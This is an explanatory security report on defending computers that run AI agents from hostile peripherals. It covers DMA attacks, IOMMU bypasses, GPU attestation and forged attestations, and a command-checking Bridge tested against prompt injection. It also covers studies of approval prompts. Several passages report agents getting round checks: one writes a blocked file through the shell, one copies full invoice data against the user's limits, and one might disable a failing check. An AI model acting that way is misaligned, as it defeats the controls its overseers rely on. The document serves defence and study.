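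Thunderbolt carries PCIe outside the case, and since version 3 it has used the USB-C socket. To reach memory, an ordinary USB device in that socket would have to exploit a flaw in the host controller, but a Thunderbolt device can do so by design. People can't reliably tell the two apart by their plugs, so Markettos and colleagues designed malicious versions of a docking station, a projector and a charger, which people borrow without much thought.

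An unrestricted device of this kind can copy or change anything in memory. The research did not include an attack on a computer running an AI model, but the likely losses can be inferred from where such a computer keeps its data. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 16 GB, which a device reading at 10 gigabits a second could copy in about 13 seconds. A running model's weights are usually in the GPU's own memory, but they normally pass through main memory when the model loads, and the operating system may keep a copy of the file there. Prompts and replies are in main memory as plain text, because network encryption ends at the program that receives them. Credentials take up the least space but may be the most valuable data, since a stolen access key lets an attacker use the owner's accounts from elsewhere. A device that can write to memory could also disable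 a program on the same computer that checks an agent's commands.

### How an IOMMU limits access

An IOMMU sits between PCIe devices and memory and checks each request. The operating system gives it a table listing the pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) that a device may use and whether the device may read or write each one. Devices use substitute addresses, which the IOMMU uses the table to convert to real ones. A request for a page that isn't in the table fails.

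Suppose a network card has to send a 1,500-byte packet stored in a 4,096-byte page of memory. The driver adds the page to the card's table and gives the card the substitute address. The card reads the packet and reports that it has finished, and the operating system then removes the page from the table. Until the page is removed, the card can also read the other 2,596 bytes, because the IOMMU can't expose less than a whole page. The protection therefore depends on what the operating system stores next to the packet and how soon it withdraws access.

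### Attacks from inside the permitted memory

Earlier attack devices mostly requested memory addresses, and an active IOMMU stopped them. Markettos and colleagues built a working fake network card by running a software model of an Intel card on a programmable chip. The operating system therefore loaded the normal driver and gave the card memory for sending and receiving packets. The team then looked at what else was in that memory.

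| System tested | IOMMU on by default | What a malicious device could do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | No, not supported | Read and change all memory |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | No, optional | Read and change nearly all memory outside one protected container |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | Yes | Read another card's VPN traffic, and start programs as administrator before 10.12.4 |
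| FreeBSD | No | Take control of the kernel |
| Linux (Ubuntu, Fedora and Red Hat) | No | Read VPN traffic and messages between local programs, or bypass the IOMMU |

The macOS, FreeBSD and Linux results come from systems with the IOMMU switched on. On macOS, some packet buffers contained the address of a function that the operating system would call when it had finished with the buffer. The card was allowed to change the page containing that address, so it replaced the address, and the Mac opened a command window with full administrator rights. FreeBSD had a similar weakness. In both cases the IOMMU enforced its table correctly, and the card accessed only memory it had permission to use.

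Linux kept these function addresses on a separate page, so that attack failed. But a 2,048-byte packet buffer could share its page with unrelated kernel data. The fake card could also delay reporting that it had finished, which kept the page accessible to the card while Linux reused the other half. The team saw decrypted VPN traffic there, and messages sent through Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. SSH login software also uses these sockets. Coding agents often reach code repositories through SSH, so the same leak from an agent's computer could be valuable to an attacker, though that is an inference.

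Another attack bypassed the IOMMU. PCIe has an optional feature called Address Translation Services (ATS), which lets a device translate addresses itself and mark its requests as already translated. Linux enabled ATS for any device that reported support for it. Like a USB descriptor, this report came from the device itself and was not checked. The fake card reported support, marked its requests as translated and gained unrestricted access.

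Device approval gave little protection. macOS didn't load drivers for unapproved Thunderbolt devices, so the team changed the fake card's vendor and device numbers to those of an approved Apple part. They could also replace the circuit board inside an approved docking station without triggering a new prompt. Windows asked the user for approval, but its prompt named only the Thunderbolt device, not the PCIe hardware behind it.

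### Defaults since 2019

In response to these findings, Apple fixed the administrator attack in macOS 10.12.4. Microsoft added Kernel DMA Protection to Windows 10 version 1803, which uses the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices but, in that version, not for internal PCIe cards. This protection needs support in the computer's firmware, so upgrading Windows on an older laptop doesn't necessarily provide it. The team's summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), also describes Intel's changes for Linux 5.0, which turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices and disabled the ATS feature used in the bypass.

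Recent laptops therefore usually have some protection on their external ports, but an owner can't confirm this just by knowing which operating system a laptop runs. On Windows, the System Information program shows whether Kernel DMA Protection is on. On Linux, a Thunderbolt controller's `iommu_dma_protection` value is 1 when the protection is on. The Linux default for internal cards depends on the processor and the kernel's build settings.

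Speed is the main reason for leaving gaps in protection. The IOMMU keeps recent address conversions in a small cache. One cache mentioned by Markettos and colleagues has 64 entries, which cover only 256 KiB at the normal page size of 4 KiB. A 16 GB model occupies about four million such pages. With 2 MiB pages, the same cache would cover 128 MiB, but each entry would expose 512 times as much memory. When the team recorded how real devices use memory, network cards kept reusing small areas, while a GPU's requests were spread widely. Strict protection may therefore slow an AI server more than an office computer.

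A safer method is to copy the data into memory that holds nothing else and let the device reach only that copy. This keeps neighbouring data out of the device's reach, but the copying also takes time. The owner of a robot that uses only USB cameras and serial adapters has a simpler option, because many computers have a firmware setting that limits the USB-C socket to USB and display signals. Without PCIe at that socket, a malicious dock can't use DMA through it, and the robot's cameras and adapters still work.

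### Proving identity with a secret key

The fake network card succeeded partly because anyone can copy an identity number. Cryptographic proof of identity relies on a secret key inside the device instead. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The maker puts a secret key in each device and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The computer checks the certificate against a root key from the maker that it already holds.
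2. The computer sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The device signs the nonce with its secret key, and the computer checks the signature with the public key from the certificate.
4. The device includes a measurement in the signed reply. This is a hash of its firmware, which the computer compares with a list of approved values.

The last two steps usually produce one signature, which can be written as Sign(secret key, nonce, measurement). Each part blocks a different attack:

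| If the check leaves out | An attacker can |
|---|---|
| The maker's certificate | Create a new key and claim any identity |
| The fresh nonce | Replay an answer recorded from the genuine device |
| The signature | Copy the certificate, which is public |
| The firmware measurement | Use a genuine device with altered firmware |

The fourth row covers the reprogrammed webcam. Something other than the replaceable firmware has to take the measurement, typically a small program in permanent memory that runs first, because altered firmware could report the old hash. Any copy of the device can reproduce USBGuard's descriptor hash, but not the signature that comes with the firmware hash.

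In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of certificate and challenge for brain-computer interfaces. They consider a physical unclonable function a stronger source for the key. The function derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so the factory never has to record it. They also advise manufacturers to combine these proofs with signed firmware updates and tamper-evident packaging.

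### SPDM, link encryption and TDISP

PCIe devices can prove their identity using messages defined by the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard published by the industry body DMTF. With SPDM, a computer can request a device's certificates, send it a challenge and obtain signed measurements. The two sides can also agree on encryption keys during the exchange, which ties the keys to the device that gave the proof.

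Proving a device's identity when it connects isn't enough if another device can later respond in its place, as happened on the USB hubs that Dumitru and colleagues tested. PCIe addresses this with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts packets on the link and detects altered, replayed or reordered ones. IDE can't detect a false reading that the genuine device itself encrypted.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) adds rules for attaching a device to a trusted execution environment, or TEE, which the processor isolates from other software on the computer. One common kind is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. Under TDISP, the device first locks its configuration. The virtual machine then obtains a report of the locked settings and checks it together with the device's identity and measurements.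 If it accepts them, the virtual machine starts the device's interface. If the locked settings later change, the interface enters an error state and the virtual machine has to begin again.

Once accepted, the device can use the virtual machine's private memory directly. This is faster than passing encrypted copies through shared memory, but accepting a hostile device gives it access to the data that the virtual machine was supposed to protect.

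### USB Type-C Authentication

USB has a similar scheme, USB Type-C Authentication, which uses certificates, challenges and signatures to let a computer or phone check a charger, cable or device. The USB-IF started a certification programme for it in 2019, but support is optional. Ibrahim, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) argued in *MAGNETO* that adding certificates to ordinary USB 2.0 and 3.0 devices would require completely redesigning their hardware and software.

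No public count of products that support the scheme appears to exist, so its adoption is hard to measure. It seems to have little practical effect on peripherals, because Windows and Linux still load drivers for cameras and keyboards without requiring a certificate. A computer that required one would have to refuse most existing USB hardware or make exceptions, and an attacker would then imitate an exempt device.

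### How a confidential virtual machine accepts a GPU

Data-centre GPUs are the clearest example of device attestation in AI systems. A customer who rents a GPU server may want proof that the operator can't read the prompts or copy the model's weights. The main processor can encrypt the memory of the customer's virtual machine, but the model runs on the GPU, so the virtual machine must also check whether the GPU can be trusted.

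*PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, describes how a virtual machine on an Intel processor checks an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The operator's software assigns the GPU to the virtual machine, which at first treats the connection as untrusted. The virtual machine then obtains an attestation token from the GPU and uses it to check whether the GPU has the expected configuration, including its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode.

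A verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that the answer contains the fresh nonce, and that the measurements match NVIDIA's published values for the installed versions. If any check fails, the virtual machine should not send data to the GPU. If they all pass, software in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready for work. The customer also needs an attestation of the virtual machine, because a modified virtual machine could skip the GPU checks and report success.

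According to NVIDIA's release notes, one setup for H100 GPUs requires GPU firmware 1.8.0 or later, version 2.5.0 or later of the local verifier, and a suitable operating system on the server. The GPU and the virtual machine exchange data through a bounce buffer, which sits outside protected memory and holds only encrypted copies of the data. The GPU therefore doesn't need direct access to the virtual machine's private memory.

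*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the NVIDIA system, notes that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and has full rights to configure the GPU. Breaking the processor's protection therefore exposes the GPU's work too. The study lists flaws that researchers have found in both AMD's and Intel's versions of that protection.

A failed check doesn't always mean an attack. Some NVIDIA GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and continue to work. The repair changes the hardware measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers before version r550.127.05 don't recognise the change and report a mismatch. Updating the driver solves the problem, but an operator who sees several harmless failures may start to ignore all failures. By inference, an AI agent told to restore service might turn off the check, just as it might remove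 a USBGuard block.

### Hardware between the processor and its memory

In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the processor's part of this proof (*TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They placed an interposer, a circuit board that exposes the electrical signals, between the processor and one of its DDR5 memory modules, and recorded the traffic with an old logic analyser. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000.

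An interposer of this kind doesn't go through enumeration, has no descriptor and needs no driver, so neither an allow-list nor an IOMMU would detect it. The attack required control of the server's operating system as well as its hardware, because the recorder could observe only one memory channel and the team had to place the target data there. The most likely attacker is therefore the server's operator, or someone with the same access.

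The recorded data was encrypted deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always looked the same. To sign an attestation, the processor uses a secret number k, which should be different for every signature. It works through k in groups of w bits, and for each group it fetches one of 2ʷ prepared values from memory. The team worked out what each value looked like when encrypted, then identified which ones the processor fetched. Each match revealed w bits of k. If w is 4, for example, there are 16 values, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number.

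Standard algebra then gives the long-term signing key d. For a signature made up of the numbers r and s, on a message with hash h,

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n),

where n is a public constant. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to recover an Intel key that certifies other attestation keys. It came from a machine whose official status was "UpToDate", so a remote customer would have had no warning. With this key, the team could sign false reports for software running without any protection.

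The team also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the software managing the server, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus.

### What the forged reports meant for GPUs

Without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, Chuang and colleagues used a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as though the GPU were in their own. In tests with two applications, a notebook service and a front end for a language model, the GPU check passed while the work ran without any TEE protection. An operator who did this in a real service could read users' prompts while showing them valid NVIDIA signatures.

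A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this kind of substitution, because the operator can forward it to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return the signed answer. The customer relies on honest software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to that machine. If the processor report can be forged, the customer can no longer be sure the software is honest. This explanation is inferred from the attack's result. It suggests that a verifier needs proof that the GPU and the virtual machine are connected, as well as a valid signature from each.

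*TEE.fail* was one of several attacks on memory protection in this period:

| Attack | What the attacker added | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | A passive interposer on DDR4 memory | A way to recognise encrypted data and attack Intel SGX keys |
| Battering RAM | An active interposer that redirects memory requests | Read and write access to memory protected by Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | A passive interposer on DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD signing keys, and false attestations |
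| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Nothing, because the attack uses software | The secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys |

SGX is Intel's older system for protecting individual programs. Intel stresses that WireTap and Battering RAM both require direct physical access to the hardware. Price is no longer much of a barrier to Battering RAM, whose circuit board cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind the attack.

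The software attack in the last row doesn't even require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes running custom code on the security processor inside the AMD chip, then exploiting weak access controls to read the secret. Someone who has that secret could presumably calculate the keys for newer firmware versions too. Even if the processor's owner then installed an update, a customer couldn't be sure that a signature attesting to the new version was genuine.

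Intel and AMD did not promise a fix for *TEE.fail*. Intel's *TEE.fail* notice (2025) confirms that the method works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and states that AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

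The makers' position is reasonable for a company that runs its servers in its own locked room, but much less helpful to a customer who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. *PAL*M* also excludes interposers and swapped GPUs, so a customer relying on its design would still need some assurance about the building's security. Some services have responded by checking that a processor is in a known data centre, or by accepting only particular processors in secure locations. This is in effect another allow-list, but of processors that someone has vouched for in person.

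### Physical fingerprints

Most USB devices have no secret key, but each one differs slightly in its electronics. *MAGNETO* identifies USB sticks by the weak magnetic signals they give off while starting up. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it on 59 sticks from 17 brands. With an inexpensive radio receiver, the system recognised the brand and model with 98.2% accuracy after observing a stick for 1.08 seconds. The paper calls this accuracy a minimum in one place and a maximum in another. With a more capable spectrum analyser, the system identified the individual stick at least 91.2% of the time.

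The owner has to record the signals from each approved stick in advance, on the same computer that will do the checking, because the signals depend on the computer as well as the stick. The team envisages a separate test computer, in a place with little electrical interference, where employees would check a stick before using it on anything important.

At 91.2% accuracy, about one identification in eleven is wrong. That is too many errors to admit or block a device on this test alone, but the result could usefully prompt a closer inspection. Someone could also swap or reprogram the stick after the test, before it reaches the next computer.

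Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in *SFPF* to wireless devices whose internal parts an attacker has replaced. Such a device can keep its passwords, software and network identity, so it still passes the usual checks. But the new parts slightly change the polarisation of its radio signal, the direction in which the signal's electric field oscillates. The change may be undetectable from one side of the device and clear from another, so the team measures the signal at several frequencies and from several directions.

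Enrolment takes place before the device goes into service. The owner measures every authorised device with its genuine parts, and a neural network learns to reduce each set of measurements to a list of features. The network needs no examples of tampered devices. At a later inspection, the system calculates how far the new features are from the average for each enrolled device:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

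Here h contains the new features, μ is the average for one enrolled device, and Σ describes how much each feature normally varies. A difference in a stable feature therefore counts for more than the same difference in a variable one. The system reports a device as anomalous if its distance from even the closest enrolled device exceeds a set limit.

The team considered replacements of the antenna, the radio circuit and the digital module, separately and in every combination. With a strong signal, the system achieved an F1 score of 87.3% to 90.4% for anomalous devices. F1 combines the share of tampered devices that the system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a system that scores 90% still misses some devices or raises some false alarms.

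The measurements require a special antenna and controlled conditions, and every authorised repair requires enrolling the device again. Huang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the enrolment records. Their tests concern replaced hardware, so they don't show whether the method would detect malicious firmware on a camera with its original parts. The owner needs a firmware measurement to detect that.

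### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed measurement identifies the firmware, but the approved firmware may have a flaw. If the two Lenovo webcams had supported attestation, a camera with its original firmware would have passed, even though it would accept a malicious update over USB. To reject that camera, the verifier would have to stop accepting versions older than 4.8.0, so someone has to keep the list of approved measurements up to date.

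Most measurements also describe the firmware as it was when the device started. An attacker who exploits a flaw later may change the program running in memory without changing the stored copy that the measurement covers, so a new challenge might produce the same valid answer. This is an inference from when the measurement takes place. Restarting the device before checking it would remove changes that existed only in memory, provided nothing reinfected it.

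For a robot, it matters which part holds the key. Thunderbolt's approval system covered the docking station's bridge chip but not the PCIe card behind it. Similarly, a certificate in a USB-to-serial adapter would prove that the adapter was genuine, but not that a particular arm was connected to it. A verifier that treated the adapter's certificate as the arm's could misidentify the arm, as Octopus could by relying on the adapter's vendor and product numbers.

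A genuine device can also deliver harmful data, such as a picture of a staged scene or a document with hidden instructions. An agent that receives only the word "verified" may treat everything the device sends as verified. The verifier should therefore report exactly what it checked, such as the maker, the unit and the firmware version.

The IOMMU should therefore stay on even for devices that prove their identity. A network card with a valid certificate needs access to its packet buffers, but it doesn't need to read the agent's credentials on the same memory page.

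## Limits on the driver and on the agent's commands

A device that has passed an allow-list and proved its identity can still exploit a flaw in its driver or mislead the agent into sending a harmful command. The owner can limit the damage by confining the driver, so that a flaw in it exposes less of the system, and by having a program outside the model check every command.

### Moving the driver out of the kernel

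Most Linux drivers run inside the kernel and share its memory. If the sensor driver without a length check ran there, the 168 extra bytes could overwrite the kernel's data, and an attacker who chose those bytes well could take control of the whole computer. Drivers make up about 70% of the kernel's source code, according to *Understanding the Attack Surface in Device Driver Isolation Frameworks* (Yongzhe Huang, Kaiming Huang and colleagues, 2024). Drivers accounted for between 17% and 59% of the kernel vulnerabilities reported in each year from 2014 to 2023.

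Driver isolation runs the driver somewhere with fewer rights. The survey covers 20 such systems, which use several methods:

| Method | How it confines the driver | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The processor blocks access to kernel memory, and data passes in messages | Copying data back and forth takes time |
| Virtual machine | The driver gets its own memory, and requests pass through the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) | Few systems check the data in those requests |
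| Checks added to the driver's code | Each write to memory is tested before it happens | Most systems skip reads for speed, so the driver can still read secrets |
| Memory-safe language | The language prevents overflows and similar errors | Someone has to rewrite or annotate the driver |

Many of these systems are designed for drivers that may crash, not drivers that an attacker controls. Nooks, an early example, let the isolated driver read kernel memory and run privileged instructions, so it would contain accidental faults much better than deliberate attacks.

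The servers that Octopus generates are ordinary Python programs that run outside the kernel, but the operating system's camera driver usually runs inside it. Each server has all the rights of the user who started it, so a hostile camera that exploited a flaw in the server's image library could read that user's files. An owner could prevent much of this by running the server under a separate account that can open only the camera. This is an inference from how such programs run.

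### What still gets through

An isolated driver still has to exchange data with the kernel, so an attacker who controls the driver controls the data it sends. In one Linux driver that Yongzhe Huang and colleagues examined, a single number determines both how many times the kernel repeats a loop and how far it reaches into a list. A false value can send the kernel past the end of the list, even though the driver never touches kernel memory directly. A driver can also take a shared lock and never release it, which can freeze the computer. If the driver and the kernel share memory, the driver can change a value after the kernel has checked it. The kernel can prevent this by copying the value first, then checking and using only the copy.

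The team counted potential weaknesses of this kind with a program that analyses source code. They assumed that the attacker could run any code inside the driver, but that the kernel's memory was protected and the driver could call only approved functions. The program found an average of 33 potential weaknesses per driver, and more than 100 in large drivers. Extra protections, such as restricting the order in which the driver's code can run, reduced the average only to about 28. Such analysis can raise false alarms, so some of these weaknesses may not be real. But the results suggest that everything an isolated driver passes to the kernel needs to be checked carefully, and few of the 20 systems do this.

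Isolating the driver also requires an IOMMU, because a compromised driver could otherwise instruct its device to overwrite kernel memory. Isolation does not prevent a device from sending the AI system a false image.

### Cinch

Cinch, the system that Angel and colleagues built, treats an attached USB device like an unknown computer on a network and puts a kind of firewall in front of it. Data from the device takes this route:

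1. The IOMMU confines the USB host controller to the memory of a virtual machine, which the team calls the red machine.
2. The red machine runs a cut-down version of Linux. It collects what the device sends and forwards it over a simulated network connection.
3. A program called the Gateway inspects the traffic and can block or rewrite it.
4. The protected computer, or blue machine, is a second virtual machine with ordinary Windows or Linux. It receives the approved traffic through a simulated USB controller.

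The owner chooses which rules the Gateway applies. Compliance rules block a device that breaks the USB specification, and further rules can set stricter limits for a particular driver. Signatures block data that matches a known attack. The Gateway can also allow some of a device's functions and refuse others, or send a function to a separate sandbox.

Strict rules are hard to apply because legitimate devices also deviate from the specification. Nearly every device tested did so in some small way. The compliance rules also cover only five classes of device, including storage and keyboards but not video, so a webcam would only have to satisfy the general USB rules.

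The team tested Cinch against published exploits, randomly generated devices and attacks by a red team, a group assigned to break the system. After each exercise with exploits, the developers could study the successful attacks, add signatures and try again.

| Test | Attacks | Blocked at first | Blocked after new signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published exploits | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Random devices | 10,000 | 10,000 | Not needed |
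| Configurations that crashed older systems | 13 | 13 | Not needed |
| Red team, round 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Red team, round 2 | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| Red team, round 3 | 23 | 18 | 19 |

The results in the first two rows are weaker than they look. Of the 16 published exploits that Cinch blocked immediately, 12 failed because of rules the team had written from public descriptions of those same flaws, and only four failed because of the general compliance rules. The 12 show that Cinch can shield a driver until someone repairs it. None of the 10,000 random devices harmed an unprotected computer either.

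The red-team exercise better shows how Cinch handles unfamiliar attacks, although the red team's members also co-wrote the paper and planted some of the flaws they exploited. Each round included the attacks from earlier rounds, and by the third the red team had Cinch's source code. The four attacks that still worked changed their data each time, so no signature matched. Two of the first-round attacks had succeeded because they exploited the file system and the software that handles key presses, which Cinch's USB rules don't cover. A signature for the file-system attack later blocked every storage device that used the same common format, so it had to be removed.

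Cinch added little delay. A message to a network adapter and back took less than 2.5 milliseconds, even with encryption. Other costs were higher:

| Reading a 1 GB file from a USB 3 drive | Direct connection | With Cinch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3.4 Gbps | 2.1 Gbps |
| Processor use | 5.6% | 38.2% |
| Memory | 9 MB | 207 MB |

Angel and colleagues warn that audio and video devices may need stricter timing than Cinch can provide, so Cinch may not suit an agent's camera.

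A hidden keyboard that follows the specification would pass the compliance rules. To stop it, the owner would have to refuse the keyboard function or require a certificate. Cinch supports certificates through a small adapter that encrypts an older device's traffic. Presumably, this would also defeat the injection attacks on USB hubs, because another device on the hub couldn't produce validly encrypted replies. But the adapter can't verify that whatever is plugged into it is trustworthy.

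A device could take over the red machine, and the attacker could then try to break out through the hypervisor. This would be harder than attacking the protected computer directly, but still possible.

### How a lamp command is checked

Cinch inspects what a device sends to the computer. Per-call authorisation works in the other direction, with a program outside the model checking every command before it reaches the device. Octopus has no such check. *Device Context Protocol*, by Dongxu Yang, proposes one for devices with very small processors, such as lamps and sensors.

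A program called the Bridge runs on the computer between the model and the device. It holds a manifest for each device, a file in which someone has listed the device's operations, their inputs and the permission each one requires. The paper's example is a lamp:

| Operation | Input or result | Permission | Dry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `set_brightness` | Level, from 0 to 100 percent, and fade time in milliseconds (normally 0) | `lamp.write` | Yes |
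| `read_brightness` | Returns a percentage | `lamp.read` | Not listed |

Each input's definition includes its unit, and the Bridge shows the unit to the model. This should prevent some mistakes, such as sending 72 to a heater that expects Celsius when the user meant Fahrenheit.

At the start of a session, the Bridge issues a capability token, which lists the permissions the model has been given and when they expire. The token ends with a code calculated from its contents and a secret:

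code = HMAC(secret, permissions and expiry time).

HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly calculate without the secret. If a misled agent added a permission to its own token, the HMAC result would no longer match, and the Bridge would reject the token.

Suppose the token includes `lamp.read` and `lamp.write`, and the user asks for half brightness. The model calls `set_brightness` with a level of 50. The Bridge checks that the token is genuine and current, that it includes `lamp.write`, and that 50 is a number between 0 and 100. A level of 150 would fail the range check. The Bridge then fills in a fade time of 0, packs the command into 19 bytes and sends it to the lamp, which dims and replies.

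If the model reads a planted instruction and calls `reboot`, one of the test lamp's operations, the token lacks the permission needed to restart the lamp. The Bridge returns the error `capability_required` and sends nothing to the lamp. Like NetInjectBench's gate, the Bridge never reads the planted instruction.

An operation can also offer a dry run, in which the device predicts the result without acting. The paper recommends this before steps that are hard to undo, such as unlocking a door. A dry run protects against an agent's mistakes but not against a hostile device, which could return a false prediction or carry out the command anyway. This limit is inferred from the fact that the prediction comes from the device.

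### What the lamp test measured

Yang gave five language models adversarial prompts in six categories, including wrong units, commands the model had no permission to give, and prompt injection. Yang recorded the 675 calls the models produced and ran each one through the checks of the Device Context Protocol, plain MCP and IoT-MCP, an earlier system that brings MCP to small devices. *Device Context Protocol* credits IoT-MCP with showing that the idea works on 22 types of sensor, but says IoT-MCP doesn't deal with authentication, permissions or harmful calls from a model.

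The Bridge refused all 138 calls that tried to restart the lamp without permission, while plain MCP and IoT-MCP refused none. In the injection category, it refused 125 of 160 calls (78%), compared with two (about 1%) for the others. Only seven of the 160 calls tried to restart the lamp. In the other 153, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and limits on the label's length and characters stopped 118 of these. The remaining 35 would have stored the text on the lamp. Storing it is harmless in itself, but an agent that later read the label might follow the attacker's instruction.

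The 100% result is expected from a working permission check, because the token never included the permission to restart. The 78% is less certain. In a first run on 295 calls, apparently part of the final set, the Bridge stopped only 30% of injections because it had no rules for text. Yang then added the limits on length and characters, and the rate on the same calls rose to 50%. The 78% was therefore measured at least partly on calls that had already influenced the rules, and the Bridge might stop a smaller share of new attacks. A chart caption in the paper still shows the older 50%.

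The range and unit checks refused fewer calls, 11% in the out-of-range category and 6% in the unit category, mainly because the models had usually corrected the bad values themselves. A command with the wrong unit can also fall within the permitted range, in which case the Bridge does not refuse it.

One author designed the protocol, ran the tests and reported the results. The tests left out leading closed models such as Claude and GPT. They also left out every prompt that didn't lead to a call, so the percentages measure how often the Bridge refused calls, not how often an attack would succeed overall. For IoT-MCP, the tests used a general format check instead of the complete system.

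A carefully written web interface using the OpenAPI standard matched the Bridge's results, so the protection evidently comes from explicit permissions and limits, whichever protocol is used. The new protocol's advantage is its small size. It adds 27.6 KB of program code to a small device and uses 0.6 KB of working memory. The Bridge's checks also added almost no delay, with a command taking 15.60 milliseconds with them and 15.59 milliseconds in a comparable setup without them.

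### What the Bridge cannot judge

The Bridge relies on the manifest for its limits. If someone enters a maximum of 180 degrees for a joint that breaks at 120, the Bridge will allow a move to 150. An agent that wrote the manifest from the device's own text would let a hostile device set its own limits. The Bridge could also apply a correct manifest to a spoofed device. These points are inferences from where the Bridge gets its information.

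An attacker who controls the Bridge controls every device behind it. *Device Context Protocol* calls the Bridge the only trust boundary, and devices normally treat any command they receive as already checked by the Bridge. A device can optionally check a code on each message using a secret it shares with the Bridge. The message doesn't indicate whether it includes a code, so the Bridge and the device must both be configured correctly.

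An agent might also bypass the Bridge. Li and colleagues found that when a coding agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell instead, because the check was in the tool. Similarly, an agent that could open the lamp's serial port from the shell could send the lamp any command. The operating system therefore has to reserve the port for the Bridge's account, and the agent must not be able to use that account.

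Permitted commands can still do harm. The paper acknowledges that its tokens can't limit particular values or how often the model sends a command. A model with `lamp.write` could switch the lamp between 0 and 100 percent several times a second, and every call would be valid. A robot arm could strike someone even if every joint stayed within its permitted range. To prevent such harm, the checks would need to account for speed, the arm's surroundings and earlier commands.

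In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose combining fixed rules with checks that depend on the situation. They point out that a fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved recipient, but not from sending too much to an approved one. Their design places both kinds of check outside the agent, but they have not tested it. If a language model judges the situation, an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

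*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower version that records where each file came from. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report and then asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are approved, so only the report's history reveals the problem. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The same method could presumably detect that a report contains a photograph from a camera whose pictures must stay in the building.

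### Whether people read approval prompts

Many systems leave the remaining decisions to a person. The evidence on how well this works comes from studies of software commands and everyday digital tasks, and none of the studies below involved attached hardware.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). During a coding task, 1,053 paid testers each received one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and testers who aren't working on their own projects may be less careful than usual. But Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use.

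Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more often than others did for six of the seven types of action. This is discouraging for robots, where one would hope for closer review.

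People without a software background did somewhat better when the requests were in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things, and blocked only about 40%. This group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. "Never" rules worked every time, but participants seldom chose them.

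The content of the approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but can authorise any code inside the script. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval. Hardware onboarding probably has the same problem because it often involves setup scripts.

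Hossain and colleagues compared different prompts in a study with 80 volunteers:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

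More information clearly helped, but the last version may not be better than the full log, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four.

### When to ask a person

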